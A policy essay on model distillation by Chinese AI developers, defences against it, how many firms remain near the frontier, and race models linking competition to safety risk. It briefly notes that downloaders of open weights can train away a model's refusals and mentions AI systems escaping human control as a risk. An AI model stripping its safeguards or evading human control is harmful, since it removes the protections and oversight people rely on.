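Distillation probably accounts for much less. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. If the leading developers' training compute were in the same proportion, the follower would have 19 per cent as much as the leader. The formula then gives a lag of eight months, which matches CAISI's figure for V4 Pro without any contribution from distillation. A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much one company has for training, so the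 two shares are best treated as rough limits.

If followers could no longer distill, a setback of a few months, concentrated in the skills they copied most, seems more likely than either extreme. If distillation is worth a fixed compute multiplier, losing it would add those months to the lag only once. The lag would keep growing only if copying saved followers a larger share of the cost each year, and Lambert expects the reverse.

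### Kimi K3's trouble with exploits

Kimi K3 seemed to offer outsiders a way to detect copying. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts the model within three points of Claude Fable 5 on general tests, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far weaker than the leading American models at cyberattacks.

The institutes tested the model on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tried to go from triggering it to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target computer. They also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2.

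| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on the V8 flaws | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. A follower collecting Claude's answers would therefore get plenty of ordinary programming but almost nothing on exploits, and a model trained on those answers would have the same gap. The institutes turned off these filters when they tested the American models, so they measured skills that no ordinary customer could have copied.

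Kimi K3's results in mathematics count against this explanation. Claude doesn't block mathematics, and the security agencies list mathematics among the skills that Moonshot distilled. Yet Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. Kimi K3 may struggle with the hardest problems in both fields just because it has a weaker base model or had less RL.

Kimi K3's profile may not be unusual. AISI had estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and The Decoder considers the new results consistent with that. Kimi K3's general lag on the ECI was 4.4 to 6.1 months, so by that measure it is about as far behind in cyberattacks as it is overall.

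A score of zero also exaggerates the difference. With 41 tasks, a model whose true success rate was 7 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing them all. Taking full control of a target requires a sequence of steps, so modest weaknesses compound. If an exploit took five steps, a model that managed each one 87 per cent of the time would succeed in about half of its attempts, while one that managed each step 50 per cent of the time would succeed in only 3 per cent. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models managed it six and seven times.

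There is also little sign that Fable 5 in particular made much difference to Kimi K3. The public got access to Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most about six and a half weeks to use it. Moonshot could have collected the data quickly, though. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, a rate that would yield a million examples in two days.

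Using Fable 5's answers in time for Kimi K3 would have been harder. According to third-party notes in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model, then used RL to train nine specialist versions, and then combined these by on-policy distillation, with its own specialists as teachers. Copied answers are most useful in fine-tuning, the first stage. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 but could help later models. The agencies maintain that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data, but they don't show how Moonshot used it. Older Claude models, which the agencies also list, are more likely to have been Kimi K3's teachers.

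### A study that could separate the causes

A developer could measure the effect directly by taking one strong base model and giving it the same post-training four times, changing only the source of the worked solutions:

- none, as with R1-Zero;
- the best open-weight model;
- a closed frontier model;
- human experts, for the same money.

Each version would need the same amount of RL afterwards, because RL may erase an early advantage. Testing the versions on private questions would show how much of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar problems. The difference between the closed teacher and the open-weight one matters most for policy, since followers would still have open-weight teachers if American companies managed to cut off access to their closed models. Followers could run this experiment most realistically, but they have little reason to publish the results.

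American companies could learn something similar without the followers' cooperation. If Anthropic detected a campaign covering 200 narrow skills, it could choose 100 of them at random and make its answers on those less useful for training. It could then test the follower's next model on all 200. If the model did equally well on both halves, the copied answers probably contributed little. The experiment would tend to underestimate the effect, because the follower might fill the gaps from another teacher or improve at one skill by practising another, but it would still be far better evidence than the number of exchanges.

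### Account checks

Anthropic has strengthened identity checks for the types of account fraudsters used most, such as those for students, start-ups and security researchers, and it looks for suspicious patterns in requests. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for light identity checks on all heavy users and limits on how fast they can send requests. They favour tough action even though they concede that nobody knows how much capability distillation transfers. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers, who can switch to a competitor.

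Anthropic's defences against distillation don't appear to have worked so far. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic announced them, and it collected more in 45 days than the three earlier campaigns combined. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Limits on each account's use would not help much either. The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, spread evenly over 25,000 accounts, come to about 26 per account per day. A programmer could easily send more, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop ordinary work. The company has to recognise that thousands of accounts are acting together.

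### Altering the answers

The three agencies also advise companies to secretly change the answers they give suspected distillers, for instance by reducing the depth of the reasoning. A distiller who knew could switch to another account. The Next Web objects that customers whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Such mistakes could be very common, because honest accounts vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose that 25,000 of a company's 5 million accounts are fraudulent, and that its detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. (The total number of accounts and the error rates are invented.)

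No company has published evidence that altered answers have slowed a real follower, and later RL on the student model could undo some of the damage.

### Sharing information

A developer that spreads its requests over several American companies looks like a smaller customer to each of them. If the companies compared records, they could see the whole campaign more easily. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and says that partners who had seen the same actors helped it identify who was behind some of the accounts.

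The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, would be a natural place to do this. But competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the rules in its June letter, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies recommended more sharing in September but, as SecureWorld notes, did not say who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

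Sharing information burdens the companies less than most other measures, apart from the legal risk and the awkwardness of telling rivals about their own weaknesses. The visible benefit so far is better attribution. None of the companies has shown that sharing led to fewer successful campaigns.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios's office sent government departments a memorandum on distillation (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). It directed the departments to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign developers accountable. The Next Web (2026) reports that the memorandum included no sanctions.

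In the same memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that models made by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The security agencies later made a much stronger claim, describing distillation as the core of Chinese development.

The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026). In June, a presidential memorandum on national security called for partnerships with companies to protect their models, according to Caixin Global.

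These steps cost the leading companies almost nothing but had no obvious effect. Alibaba's alleged campaign started the day before the April memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

### Legal action

The companies have mostly lobbied the government instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that this was because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether a model's outputs qualify as trade secrets, and laws against unauthorised computer access are a better fit because the developers used false accounts. Either way, American courts can't easily punish people in China. Wildeford and Bearman suggest suing the services that resell access, some of which may be within the courts' reach.

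Export controls don't currently cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, said in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that querying a model "through an API is not exporting the model". (An API is the connection through which customers' software sends requests.) The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to some cloud uses of American technology, but it was still in committee in June.

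The government could punish the developers by other means. Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and then imposing financial sanctions if they continue. It acknowledges that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

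The government already took the first step against one of the accused developers, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI), when it put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The security agencies say that Z.ai had still distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. This shows that a listing doesn't block access to American models. The case isn't a fair test of deterrence, though, because Z.ai had no prospect of getting off the list by giving up distillation.

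Broader restrictions would also hurt American companies. In July the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other firms signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global. A few weeks later Meta released an open-weight model and highlighted its own use of distillation. A ban aimed at false accounts would not affect such work, but it would be no easier to enforce in China.

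### Limiting who can use the strongest models

Distilling a model requires access to its outputs. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, and has since extended the programme to about 150 more. The public first got a similarly capable model, Fable 5, in June. Until then, followers had to learn from weaker models unless someone in the programme gave them access.

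Withholding the best model is the most reliable of the measures and the most expensive. The company loses sales, and its customers may go elsewhere. Its competitors must also withhold their best models, because a follower can learn from whichever strong model is easiest to reach. Lambert thinks no leading lab will stop selling access through an API for long.

The US Commerce Department also imposed limits on 12 June, when it used its export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Members of the House called this a "significant new application" of those powers, according to Duncan (2026), *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. In an August letter, senators warned that such unpredictable decisions gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models (U.S. Senate, 2026). If that happened, restrictions that slowed followers' technical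 progress could still help them commercially.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access would set Chinese labs back temporarily and hurt independent labs most. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own from videos and devices, and a Chinese data industry would grow to meet the remaining demand.

The leaders can't keep their best models to themselves indefinitely, because they need the revenue to pay for the next ones. Much of that revenue has to come from selling the same answers that followers use as training data.

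## How many developers would remain at the frontier

More developers seem to be close to the frontier at the end of 2026 than in early 2025, although how many more depends on which tests one trusts. Amodei's forecast implies that rising training costs push developers out, which should have reduced the number.

### The count

The number of developers at the frontier changes quickly, so a count needs a date as well as a rule for who qualifies. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By 17 July, six companies did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

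In the table below, a developer's lag is the time, rounded to the nearest month, since any company's public model first reached the score of that developer's best public model on a general index. A developer counts as being at the frontier if its lag is less than 51 days, because Cloutier and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI together release a new model about that often. Under a much stricter limit, a leader would drop out whenever a rival released a model. Each row includes the developers in the rows above it.

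| Distance behind | 31 March 2025 | US / China | 3 December 2026 | US / China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | Google | 1 / 0 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 / 0 |
| Within three months | Also Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 4 / 0 | Also Meta, Moonshot | 4 / 1 |
| Within six months | No others | 4 / 0 | Also Alibaba, Amazon, Tencent | 5 / 3 |
| Within twelve months | Also DeepSeek, Meta | 5 / 1 | Also DeepSeek, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Z.ai | 6 / 5 |

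The first row makes Google look more isolated in March 2025 than it was, because developers released models less often then and three companies were close behind. Google had just taken the lead on the ECI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI scored at 144.6. OpenAI's o1, by then 104 days old, had 142.7, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 mini about a point below o1. The positions of DeepSeek and Meta follow from the dates Raschka gives for R1 and Llama 3.1. Alibaba may also belong in the last row, because Cloutier and colleagues found its Qwen2.5-72B close to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

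In December 2026 Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5.2, and by Raschka's count Moonshot was 93 days behind and Amazon 177. Moonshot is in the three-month row only because of rounding, as it was two days over the limit. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released on 28 October, topped the Intelligence Index in *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*. According to Artificial Analysis, in mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the index and Google released a slightly better Gemini. Neither Google nor OpenAI can be much more than a month behind.

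The other six positions are estimates. Meta was the third-ranked company in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and has since released a stronger model, Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models, places Tencent's Hy4 alongside Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that in August Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max matched Claude Opus 4.8, a model from late May. Alibaba then released Qwen4 Max in November. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 in July, so judging by that model, the company is at least six months behind.

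The ranking also depends on the kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives models tasks from 44 occupations and rates the models by blind comparisons of their work. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. Alibaba and DeepSeek ranked ahead of Google, and no OpenAI model made the top fifteen.

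The biggest change in the table is in the six-month row, which grew from four developers to eight. But *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models trail by roughly four months more on private tests than on public ones. If we add four months to the lags of Amazon and the Chinese developers, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI remain in that row, which is still as many as in March 2025. This correction is harsh, because Artificial Analysis already uses some private tests.

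### What a model has to earn

A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and the cost is the same whether it gets a thousand customers or a million. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month after running costs, until a competitor matches it and the profit disappears. The developer breaks even after five months. It loses $1 billion if a competitor catches up in four months and makes $3 billion if that takes eight.

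The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how many developers can pay for leading models out of their earnings:

number of developers = total monthly margin × months until followers catch up / cost of one model

If the leading developers together earn a margin of $4 billion a month (also an invented figure), the market can support this many of them, rounded down:

| Cost of one model | Followers catch up in 4 months | Followers catch up in 8 months |
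|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 3 | 6 |
| $15 billion | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are probably too high for any given margin, since more competitors usually mean lower prices. The table also shows that higher costs don't have to reduce the number of developers. If the cost of a model and the total margin both triple, the market can support as many developers as before.

A short lag between leaders and imitators makes following easier but reduces the number of developers that can afford to lead. Cheap imitation could therefore leave only one or two leaders and many followers. If even those leaders couldn't recover their costs, they would have to slow down, and the followers would soon have nothing new to copy.

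Other frontier developers, as well as imitators, threaten a leader's earnings. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. At the invented margin of $1 billion a month, GPT-4's lead would have earned about $12 billion and o1's just over $3 billion. Google ended o1's lead and didn't need a cheap method to do it. Stopping distillation would not bring back year-long leads as long as several rich companies are competing.

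Prices fall quickly when competitors get close. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point lower, cost $1.04. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31, less than a third as much as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model of the spring. Artificial Analysis calculated that the price of near-frontier performance had fallen by a factor of two to three in eight days.

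### What survives a match

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model can keep earning through its product and existing customers after followers match it. If the developer keeps a fifth of its margin after followers catch up at four months, it still has $1 billion to recover and earns $200 million a month, so it breaks even after nine months instead of never. By then it will probably have replaced the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor 75 days later, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already lists Astra as deprecated. In practice, then, the developer needs customers to stay for the next model.

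Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, while open-weight models were catching up faster than before on the researchers' tests. The researchers attribute part of Anthropic's success to its coding tool, Claude Code.

Two analysts gave Osmonbekov different answers about whether copying threatens Anthropic's profits. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook compared choosing between American and Chinese models to choosing between a new car and a used one, and thought American companies did not yet trust Chinese models enough to switch. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, thought Alibaba's alleged distillation could help Anthropic by making it look strategically important in the rivalry with China. But he expected investors' doubts about Anthropic's future profits to matter more.

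The leading models' everyday answers differ too little to explain the customers' loyalty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1503 points and OpenAI, in fourth place, had 1481. With that gap, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, with 1424, would still win about 39 per cent of its comparisons with Anthropic. Such a small lead in ordinary conversation gives a company very little to sell, which helps explain why the leaders put so much effort into agents and business software.

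### The case for two to four developers

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give economic reasons why the AI market might consolidate. Economies of scale let a developer with more customers spread the fixed cost of training over more sales, and economies of scope let it use the same model to serve lawyers, programmers and hospitals, which used to have separate suppliers. They describe the competition as fierce but think these economies could concentrate the market later. They also worry that the market could tip towards one company, and that companies could gain too much power by controlling several stages of production. For example, a cloud company might rent computing to developers while competing with them.

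The industry's history partly supports this. According to Artificial Analysis, only one or two companies at a time have been at the frontier of its index for most of the period since late 2022. Staying within six months of the leader now costs billions of dollars a year, and China's leading AI companies earn only a small fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If investors stopped funding them, Moonshot and Z.ai would have to find another source of money or fall behind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta would be the most likely to remain.

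Nathan Lambert points out that the consolidation people have been predicting has not arrived. In the summer of 2026, four more companies passed 50 on the Intelligence Index within six weeks. A company can also fall behind and later recover. Google ranked seventh on 4 September, behind Moonshot and Z.ai, and less than two months later its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first. Counting only the companies at the top on a given day misses the ones that have the chips, staff and money to return.

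Lambert's observation is still weak evidence about the next decade. Chipmaking took about two decades to consolidate into three leading companies, and the period of high spending in AI has only just begun.

### Who would pay to keep many developers close

Many developers could stay near the frontier even if most lost money on their models, as long as someone had another reason to fund them. Six of the eleven developers in the December 2026 count belong to companies with large businesses outside AI models: Google, Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Alibaba and Tencent. A cloud company can give a model away and profit from renting out the computers that run it. Nvidia has a similar reason to publish open-weight models, because the people who run them need chips.

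Governments may also want a model that no foreign company can withdraw. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. No such project is close enough to the frontier to appear in the count, and a country would have to spend billions of dollars every year to keep one there. Adapting an open-weight model that a company had already paid to develop would be much cheaper.

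Strategic funding can also end suddenly. A parent company may decide that it has spent enough, or stop publishing weights once its models are good enough to sell. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first list-price increase Mozilla had recorded for an open-weight model. This suggests that even DeepSeek cannot ignore its costs, though one increase doesn't show that cheap models are going away.

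### Old levels for everyone, the newest for a few

It is also possible that each level of capability spreads widely after a year or two while only a few companies ever have the newest. Falling costs make that spread likely whatever happens to the frontier. According to Mozilla, the cost of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. By September 2026 a single server could run a model that scored ten points below the best on the Intelligence Index, and a single chip could run one 23 points below the best.

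The second half depends on how much customers value the last few months of progress. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open-weight, and Chinese developers made seven of them. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. Anthropic's revenue suggests that other customers will pay a lot for the newest models. In Mozilla's survey of software developers, open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly because the tools for running them were worse.

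This outcome best fits the December 2026 count of three companies at the frontier and eleven within a year of it. It also requires the fewest changes from the present. It doesn't require followers to fail or leaders to stop investing, as long as customers keep paying extra for models that will be cheap a year later. The three companies at the frontier could change over time.

A lead of a few months matters most when the newest model can do something valuable that older ones can't do at any price. If a new model can find a drug or prove a theorem first, a copy that arrives four months later may earn nothing from that discovery. For answering customers' emails, an older model is probably good enough.

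### Whether a lead could feed on itself

All of this assumes that leaders and followers improve at similar rates. A leader could pull away if its models did much of the research on their successors, because a better model would then speed up work on the next one.

Faster research lengthens the follower's lag only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does. Suppose the leader is ahead by six months of ordinary human research. If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies, the follower can do that much research in three months, so its lag shrinks. But if the leader's better models double its speed while the follower's models raise its speed by only 50%, the leader's advantage grows to twelve months of ordinary research within a year. The follower would then need eight months to catch up to where the leader is, compared with four at the start.

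The danger to followers is therefore that leaders will do research faster. Followers that can use the leaders' public models for research should get about as much help from AI as the leaders do, except when leaders keep a model from the public, as Anthropic did for months with Mythos Preview. Leaders also have more chips, so they can run more agents and test more of their ideas.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested part of this argument by asking two models to match a training method that people had recently invented, and both failed. The result counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which models take over the search for new methods. If people still have the important ideas, those ideas can spread when researchers publish them or change jobs. But the test covered a single problem, and a lead could compound without any inventions by AI if the leader's models were consistently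 better than the follower's at speeding up coding and experiments.

So far, the public record doesn't show that being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. First place has changed repeatedly since GPT-4, and Google went from seventh to first in under two months. However, a company whose private models were doing most of its research would have less reason to release them, so its lead could grow for some time before it appeared in a count of public models.

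## What each outcome means for agreement on safety

A developer that takes extra time to test a model gives its competitors time to catch up. How much time it can take without losing its lead depends on how many competitors it has and how close they are. The size of the window therefore affects how carefully developers work and whether an agreement to be careful could last.

### A race in which caution costs speed

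*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

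A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

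*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Enmity and the number of teams have the same effect here, so two teams with an enmity of 1 take the same risks as four with an enmity of 0.5.

The paper also works out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
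|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity between them and more information all make a disaster more likely. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

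When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its lead determines how careful it can be. Call that lead Δ. To draw level, the second team would have to accept Δ less safety than the leader, so its own AI would work with probability *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. Cutting corners doesn't pay for the second team as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

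*s* = Δ / *e*

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the lead halves, the risk rises to 60 per cent.

AI developers are closest to this last case, because they can all test each other's public models. By this reasoning, a longer lag would be good for safety by giving the leader more room to be careful.

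### When a follower gambles

A longer lag looks less reassuring if the follower can choose when to act. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it may use the technology before it is safe because that gives it the best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

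A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a follower's chance of winning affects whether it should risk a disaster. In this example, a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and a rival's victory as a loss of *e*, and the rival is certain to win if the follower waits. If the follower acts now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 30 per cent chance of being beaten by the rival anyway. Its expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3*e* if it acts and *e* if it waits, so it should act if *e* is above about 0.29. If its chance of winning is only 10 per cent and its chance of causing a disaster is still 20 per cent, that threshold rises to about 0.67.

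Stafford and colleagues also found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase total risk, because states that were holding back may decide to use it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a government is sure its rival will go ahead, holding back would not protect it from the rival's mistakes, so a larger possible disaster gives it little extra reason to hold back.

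That is a prediction of what competitors will do, and it doesn't follow that they should. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing faces severe problems even if a government cares only about its own national interest and shares many of the assumptions of people who favour a race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

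### What the race models leave out

Both formal models above end when someone wins. In AI, first place has changed hands repeatedly, and a developer that loses one round can try again a few months later. This reduces the incentive to gamble on any single release. It also means that every developer's precautions matter, because if eleven developers can build a dangerous model, the least careful of them may cause the disaster.

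Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team's capability is independent of the others'. Distillation breaks this assumption, because a leader that improves its model also improves the material its followers can learn from.

Safety doesn't always slow companies down, either. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or ignores instructions, so some safety research earns back its cost. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. But he also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. The slowdown he proposes is meant to let work on the risks keep up.

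Finally, companies can watch each other's releases and respond. One could offer to delay a model if its competitors do the same, and resume if they don't. This is much easier with public releases than with private research, which competitors can't observe.

### If the window closes

In the December 2026 count, three developers are at the frontier and eleven are within a year of it. An agreement among three developers requires trust between three pairs of competitors, while an agreement among eleven requires it between 55. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, because only a few companies could afford the data centres for the largest training runs.

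The three leaders are all American, so a single government could regulate them. Limits would therefore be easiest to negotiate if the window closed, at least if the excluded developers couldn't catch up again.

However, those few companies would have great power, and the public would have to rely on their judgement or on a government's ability to control them. A race between two can also be dangerous. In the table above, two bitter rivals that know each other's capability run a 42 per cent risk of disaster. If the last two serious competitors were an American company and a Chinese one, there would be fewer competitors than today but perhaps more enmity, and the two changes could cancel out in the first formula.

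An agreement between a leader and a follower might still be possible. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager consider a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. That makes sense because a follower that is almost level may prefer to try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share.

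AI companies have plenty to share, including medical applications and safety methods. But many AI discoveries are useful for all kinds of tasks, so a leader that helped a follower build a better medical model might also be helping it build one that is better at hacking.

### If the window stays open

If cheap imitation continues, an agreement among the leaders soon stops being enough. Suppose the three leaders promise not to release models that can help an amateur attack a power grid. A follower outside the agreement reaches the same capability several months later and publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals.

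Some people favor non-proliferation, which means preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. They would track advanced chips, keep model weights secure and build safeguards into models. They argue that advanced AI could make it much easier to cause mass casualties, that some terrorists would certainly try, and that one success would be a catastrophe.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts those premises but rejects the conclusion. She distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed capability. To control the most advanced models, a government can watch a small number of enormous computing clusters. But to stop people from ever using AI to make smallpox, it has to control a capability that keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

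Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that real nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

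Toner instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widespread. During this period, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do, so they can prepare. Against cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power and water systems and get defensive tools into common use. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these only as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

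AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyberattacks, which gives a rough length for the buffer. That is enough time to fix some important software, but not to replace old equipment across an industry. The buffer is longer if "wide spread" means that the model runs on a home computer. According to Toner, that often happens only a couple of years after it needed a world-class cluster.

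If a forecast gives governments a year's notice of a capability and open-weight models then take six months to catch up, governments have 18 months to prepare. Toner therefore supports better forecasting as well as limited measures to delay the spread. Anthropic created this kind of delay when it offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations before the public.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control prevents good uses along with bad ones. They urge governments to reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. This is worth doing whether or not the window closes, because old capabilities get cheaper either way.

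But preparing society works better against some risks than others. Toner warns that very rapid progress could create several new threats at once and leave too little time to deal with any of them. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience with. Limits on frontier AI matter more for that risk.

### A computing limit that has to shrink

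Governments could limit the frontier by capping the compute for any training run. Chips and data centres are physical, so they are easier to inspect than ideas. The cap could be, for example, 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs of early 2025.

A fixed cap on compute would slow the leader but not stop it, because methods would keep improving. If the leader's compute normally grows threefold a year and its efficiency fourfold, its effective compute grows twelvefold. With compute frozen, effective compute would grow only fourfold, about 56 per cent of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Followers below the cap could keep adding compute until they reached it, which would gradually remove the leader's lead. A follower that started with 7 per cent of the permitted amount and tripled it every year would reach the cap in about two and a half years.

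To hold capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap as fast as methods improved:

| Time since the agreement | Cap if efficiency improves 4x a year | Cap if it improves 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 10²³ | 10²¹ |

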